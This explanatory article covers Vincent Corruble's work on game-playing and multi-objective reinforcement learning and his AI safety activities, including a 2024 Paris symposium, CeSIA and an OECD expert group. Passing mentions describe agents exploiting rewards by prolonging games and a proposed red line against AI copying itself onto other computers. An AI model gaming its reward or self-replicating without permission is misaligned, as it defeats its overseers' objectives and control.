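Inverse reinforcement learning avoids hand-written weights by inferring a reward function from examples of behaviour. However, most versions need a record of every move and assume all the examples come from one expert or from people who behave alike. The new method, AILAD, can learn from summary statistics and from players who behave differently from one another.

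AILAD trains two neural networks against each other. The discriminator receives the figures from a finished game and estimates the probability p that a human produced them. The other network, the agent, receives a reward of log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5, about 2.2 when p is 0.9 and about −2.2 when p is 0.1. If the agent ignores one measure, the discriminator can learn to use that measure to identify the agent's games as artificial. The agent also receives random numbers at the start of each game, which help it vary its style.

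With seven measures, AILAD came closer than CARMI to the players' range of styles on both old and new levels. It won 56% of its games on the test level, against 91% for the players and 7% for CARMI. CARMI's win rate was far higher in 2022, perhaps partly because that test drew its targets from clusters of real players. The new test drew each target independently, so the targets could include combinations that no player shows. The gap between the two methods may therefore be smaller in normal use.

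In another test, the researchers trained the discriminator beforehand and left it unchanged. The agent matched the players less well than CARMI did, so a learned reward helped only when it kept adapting to the agent's behaviour. The researchers wrote that they could offer few guarantees about the agent's overall behaviour, even with the full method.

### Several objectives, and defence

Corruble also worked on rewards with Thales, a French defence and aerospace company. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Graph Neural Networks* (2023) is about problems in which many objectives compete and their priorities change. Marc Vincent, who worked at both Thales and LIP6, wrote it with El Fallah Seghrouchni, Corruble and three Thales researchers, Narayan Bernardin, Rami Kassab and Frédéric Barbaresco.

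The method of Vincent and colleagues estimates the future reward for each objective separately, then multiplies each estimate by its weight and adds the results. An ordinary learner adds its rewards together first and estimates one total for each action. Suppose an administrator can restart computer A or computer B. The estimates for restarting A are 5 for A and 1 for B, and those for restarting B are 2 for A and 6 for B. If A has a weight of 3 and B a weight of 1, restarting A is better, by 16 to 12. With the weights reversed, restarting B is better, by 20 to 8. The network also receives the weights as an input, since they affect later decisions and therefore the estimates.

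One test was a computer-network problem of this kind, and the other was to keep independent plates spinning. The agents trained with 10 computers or plates and then faced up to 160, with new weights in every run. With 10 computers, the method scored 58.6, against 54.3 for an existing learning method and 49.7 for always restarting the offline computer with the highest weight. With 160 computers, the scores were 22.1, 19.9 and 18.4. The method kept its lead on problems much larger than those it trained on, although both tests are simple.

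The collaboration goes back to at least 2021. LIP6's publication list for El Fallah Seghrouchni includes the proceedings of a conference on AI for defence that year, with Corruble, Vincent and the three Thales researchers among the contributors.

In 2025 Corruble and others published a paper in the IEEE Conference on Artificial Intelligence about using deep reinforcement learning to allocate resources as a situation changes. Its subtitle, *Generalizing Defensive Strategies Based on Pairwise Unit Analysis*, suggests that the method compares units two at a time. This could help when the number of units changes, because a program that can judge one defender against one attacker can apply the same judgement to every pair in a larger battle. The subject is close to the Thales work, but the CSAuthors entry does not show whether Thales took part.

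### Rewards and safety

The safety questions and the reward research both concern how behaviour follows from the objectives people specify. The specialists that prolonged their games and the car that neglects safety are small examples of a problem safety researchers study. This connection is an inference, however. Corruble's biographies list game AI and safety as separate interests, and the stated purpose of the play-style papers is better and cheaper game testing.

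Corruble's contact with Berkeley extended to his games research. Russell was one of two outside reviewers of Le Pelletier de Woillemont's thesis and sat on the jury at its defence on 11 September 2023. His involvement does not show that safety motivated the thesis, because he had a technical reason to take part. The thesis drew on inverse reinforcement learning, and he and Andrew Ng had written an early paper on the subject in 2000.

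Corruble had also worked on the choice of rewards for patrolling agents 15 years before the visit, and Ubisoft had practical reasons to want the later agents, so the papers can be explained without CHAI's influence. They also do not address the question about an all-providing AI. An agent that matched every player perfectly would solve the testing problem, whereas the CHAI project is about the harm an AI could do when it already meets people's wishes.

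## AI safety research, events and policy advice from 2024

Corruble organised an AI safety symposium in Paris, where Russell spoke thirteen months after sitting on the jury for the games thesis. Corruble's role is easiest to establish for this event among his safety activities since 2024. He has also worked with a French safety organisation, belongs to an OECD expert group on the future of AI, and has appeared on the programmes of two policy conferences.

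### The Paris AI Safety Symposium

The symposium took place on the afternoon of 14 October 2024, in the main auditorium of the conference centre on Sorbonne Université's Jussieu campus. It covered the risks of AI, research that might reduce them, and the difficulty of governing the technology. Anyone who registered could attend for free. The Sorbonne Center for AI's announcement, *Paris AI Safety Symposium* (2024), names Corruble as the organiser and lists three supporters: the Sorbonne Center for AI itself, LIP6, and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety non-profit.

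| Time | Session | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00–12:00 | Introductory tutorial | Markov Grey, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Charles Martinet |
| 13:30–13:40 | Opening | Vincent Corruble |
| 13:40–15:00 | "The precautionary principle applied to AI" and "AI: What if we succeed?" | Yoshua Bengio, then Stuart Russell |
| 15:30–17:30 | "The Geopolitics of AI", then a panel discussion | Dan Nechita, then six panellists |

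CeSIA ran the morning tutorial, a side event that sold out. It was mainly for young researchers, but journalists and the general public could also register. Grey and Segerie spent the first half hour on what human-level AI would be, when it might arrive and what might limit large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Grey then covered the risks and Segerie the possible technical and political remedies, and Martinet finished with 15 minutes on regulation and international cooperation. The three drew on the first chapters of the *AI Safety Atlas*, a textbook that CeSIA was writing.

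Bengio, the first keynote speaker, is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on deep learning. In general terms, the precautionary principle in his title holds that when an activity might cause serious or irreversible harm, people should guard against it without waiting for scientific certainty. Much of the debate is about the burden of proof. Suppose a developer can't tell whether a new model would help an amateur attack a power grid. An ordinary rule might allow the release until somebody shows that the model would help, whereas a precautionary rule would require the developer to show first that it would not. The usual objection is that nobody can prove a model will never do harm, so a strict rule would block useful models along with dangerous ones.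 A workable rule has to specify how much evidence is enough.

Russell's title is a question about a different situation, in which AI research achieves its goals. It is close to one of the questions Corruble took to Berkeley in 2019, about an AI that meets every human need.

Nechita had led the technical negotiations on the EU's AI Act for the European Parliament. The Act, which sets stricter requirements for riskier uses of AI, had entered into force ten weeks earlier, on 1 August. His subject, geopolitics, complicates the case for precaution because a country that restricts its own developers may fear that other countries will go ahead.

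### The panel and its red lines

Corruble moderated the panel with Ima Bello, who led work on the international AI summits at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology. Russell and Nechita stayed on as panellists. The other four were:

- Benjamin Prud'homme, Mila's vice-president for policy, who was helping Bengio chair an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI;
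- Agnès Delaborde, head of AI evaluation at LNE, the French national laboratory for metrology and testing;
- Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder and chief executive of PRISM Eval, a Paris start-up that evaluates AI models;
- Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, a policy lead and researcher at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The university had initially announced participants from the British and French safety institutes and from Google DeepMind. Neither the British institute nor Google DeepMind appears in the final programme, and France did not yet have an institute. Sorbonne Université later changed the description of the French participants to people "working on the development of" the institute. That description fits Delaborde, since CeSIA expected LNE to set up the French body for evaluating AI.

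In a post on the online forum LessWrong introducing its work, CeSIA reported that the panel had resulted in a "unanimous interest" in setting up red lines to manage the risks of AI. A red line is a limit that developers or users must not cross, whatever the benefit. One might forbid AI systems to copy themselves onto other computers without permission. To enforce even this simple rule, somebody has to test for the behaviour, decide how many successful attempts count as crossing the line, and have the power to stop a release.

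The panellists could all want red lines and still disagree about every one of those details. None of them came from the companies that train the leading commercial models, which would bear most of the burden. CeSIA was not a neutral reporter, since it had published an opinion article, with Bengio's support, on the urgency of defining red lines. Its summary of the panel is weak evidence of Corruble's own view, because he took part as a moderator. Video recordings of the three keynotes and the panel are online.

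### Working with CeSIA

CeSIA started in March 2024, seven months before the symposium, and soon had eight employees, three freelancers and many volunteers. It teaches university courses on AI safety, advises officials and explains AI risks to the public.

In its LessWrong introduction, CeSIA writes in one place that it "organized" the symposium and in another that it "co-organized" it. The university's pages name only Corruble as organiser, with CeSIA in support. "Co-organized" fits those pages better, because CeSIA provided the whole morning session and people often use the word for help on that scale. "Organized" leaves out Corruble and the university, and is probably shorthand in a summary of achievements.

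In 2024, Corruble co-wrote a workshop paper with CeSIA researchers that proposed a benchmark, or standard test, for the safeguards used with language models.

CeSIA and Sorbonne Université worked together again on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit, which France hosted that month. The Sorbonne Center for AI's *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks* (2025) describes the two-hour session as a CeSIA initiative, co-organised with the university. It covered how national AI safety institutes can supply evidence to policymakers. The announcement listed the British institute as a participant and, subject to change, its new French counterpart INESIA and the EU's AI Office. The announcement does not mention Corruble, so the event is evidence only of a continuing link between the two institutions.

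### The OECD Expert Group on AI Futures

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists Corruble as an academic member of its Expert Group on AI Futures, a formal role in policy advice. The OECD has 38 member countries and in 2019 adopted the first intergovernmental standards on AI.

According to an OECD concept note (2023), the group's members advise on likely milestones in advanced AI, its medium- to long-term benefits and risks, policies that could influence the outcome, and good practice in AI safety. They also consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the note defines as AI that could exceed human intelligence across a broad range of activities. They give informal advice to OECD staff and to the working party of government delegates that directs the OECD's work on AI governance.

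Russell co-chairs the group with Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. The group planned to meet for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, usually online and under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The published summaries follow the rule, so they cannot show what Corruble contributed.

At the group's first meeting, in July 2023, some of the experts proposed studying "the impact of artificial agency on human autonomy", which is very close to Corruble's stated interest in what people lose when machines decide for them. The proposal evidently came from others with similar concerns, because Corruble is not on the list of participants in the OECD (2023) summary of the meeting. He may have joined later or missed the meeting, as the OECD gives no date for his membership.

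The group began with 54 experts from at least 21 countries and had grown to more than 65 members by June 2024. In the first year they used research, discussion and a survey of members to identify 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options. They then helped the OECD reduce each list to ten priorities and compare the policies with what governments were already doing.

Members disagreed about AGI from the start. At the June 2024 meeting, which the OECD (2024) summarised, several wanted to study what governments should do if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner, as some experts and company leaders had predicted. Their questions included how to keep such systems aligned with human preferences and under human control. Others thought the subject already received too much attention. They argued that AI could pose tremendous challenges without reaching AGI, that large companies often drove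 the discussion to help raise money, and that the group should start with the risks that had the best evidence. One member suggested scenarios of "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities advance dramatically but AI still has old faults, such as inventing facts.

The members also discussed risk thresholds, the points at which a developer has to take extra precautions or report to a government. Existing thresholds often depend on the computing power used to train a model, which is fairly easy to measure. Critics outside the group called such limits arbitrary. If a developer finds a way to get the same abilities with less computing power, the new model can fall below the threshold although it is just as dangerous. After the meeting, the co-chairs and OECD staff opened a public consultation on thresholds, and CeSIA writes that it also shared information with the OECD on how to set them.

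The main publication from this work, the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, came out on 14 November 2024. It presents ten benefits, ten risks and ten policy priorities. The benefits include faster scientific progress, higher productivity and better forecasting. The risks include more sophisticated cyberattacks, manipulation and fraud that damage democracy, concentration of power, failures in critical systems, and greater inequality and poverty. The policy priorities include clearer rules on who is liable for harm, investment in AI safety, adequate risk management, and red lines, which also came up on the Paris panel a month earlier.

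The two endorsements of red lines are not independent, because largely the same people were involved in both. Russell co-chaired the expert group and spoke at the symposium, Bengio had attended the group's first meeting, and Miailhe and Prud'homme belonged to the OECD's wider network of AI experts. The OECD based its report on research as well as the group's advice, and the report is not a statement that each member signed. Corruble's membership therefore does not show that he agreed with all thirty items or proposed any of them.

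The group met on the day the report was published to discuss the scientific report that Bengio was chairing, the survey on thresholds, and projects for 2025 (OECD, 2025). By March 2025 it was working on two "deep dives", according to the summary of that month's meeting (OECD, 2025). One was about what AI systems can do, and the other was about agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with increasing independence.

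In February 2026, the OECD published a more detailed look ahead, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). It describes four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and defines the level of AI in each using a trial version of the OECD's scale of AI capabilities. Governments can use the scenarios to check a policy against more than one future. For example, a five-year plan to retrain office workers might suit slow progress but come too late if progress accelerates. Corruble is not one of the six authors, but four of them had attended the expert group's first meeting. The paper has an annex on expert interviews and review.

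### Talks in 2025 and 2026

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) lists Corruble as a speaker on "Tracking Risks in the Evolution of AI" at its 2025 European conference on AI governance. The conference met at the Convention Centre Dublin on 14 and 15 May, according to the IAPP's *For speakers* (2025). Many IAPP members work on data protection and compliance, so this audience was closer to the people who apply AI rules in companies than to the researchers at the Paris tutorial.

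In 2026 Corruble was on the programme of an OECD conference on the effects of AI on jobs, skills, productivity and innovation, held from 30 March to 1 April (OECD, *2026 International Conference on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills*, 2026). The OECD's *Speakers* also lists Rossi, the expert group's co-chair, along with economists, trade unionists and business representatives. The conference was part of an OECD programme, supported by Germany, for which the expert group had planned a report in 2023. The invitation may have come through the group, though labour economics was a new setting for Corruble.

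The OECD's *Conference Agenda* (2026) describes the panels but doesn't name their members, so it doesn't show which one Corruble joined. He most likely joined "The rise of Agentic AI", on the first afternoon, given his decades of work on software agents and the interest in AI safety mentioned in his OECD speaker profile. That panel was to discuss what happens when AI "moves from following instructions to acting on our behalf".
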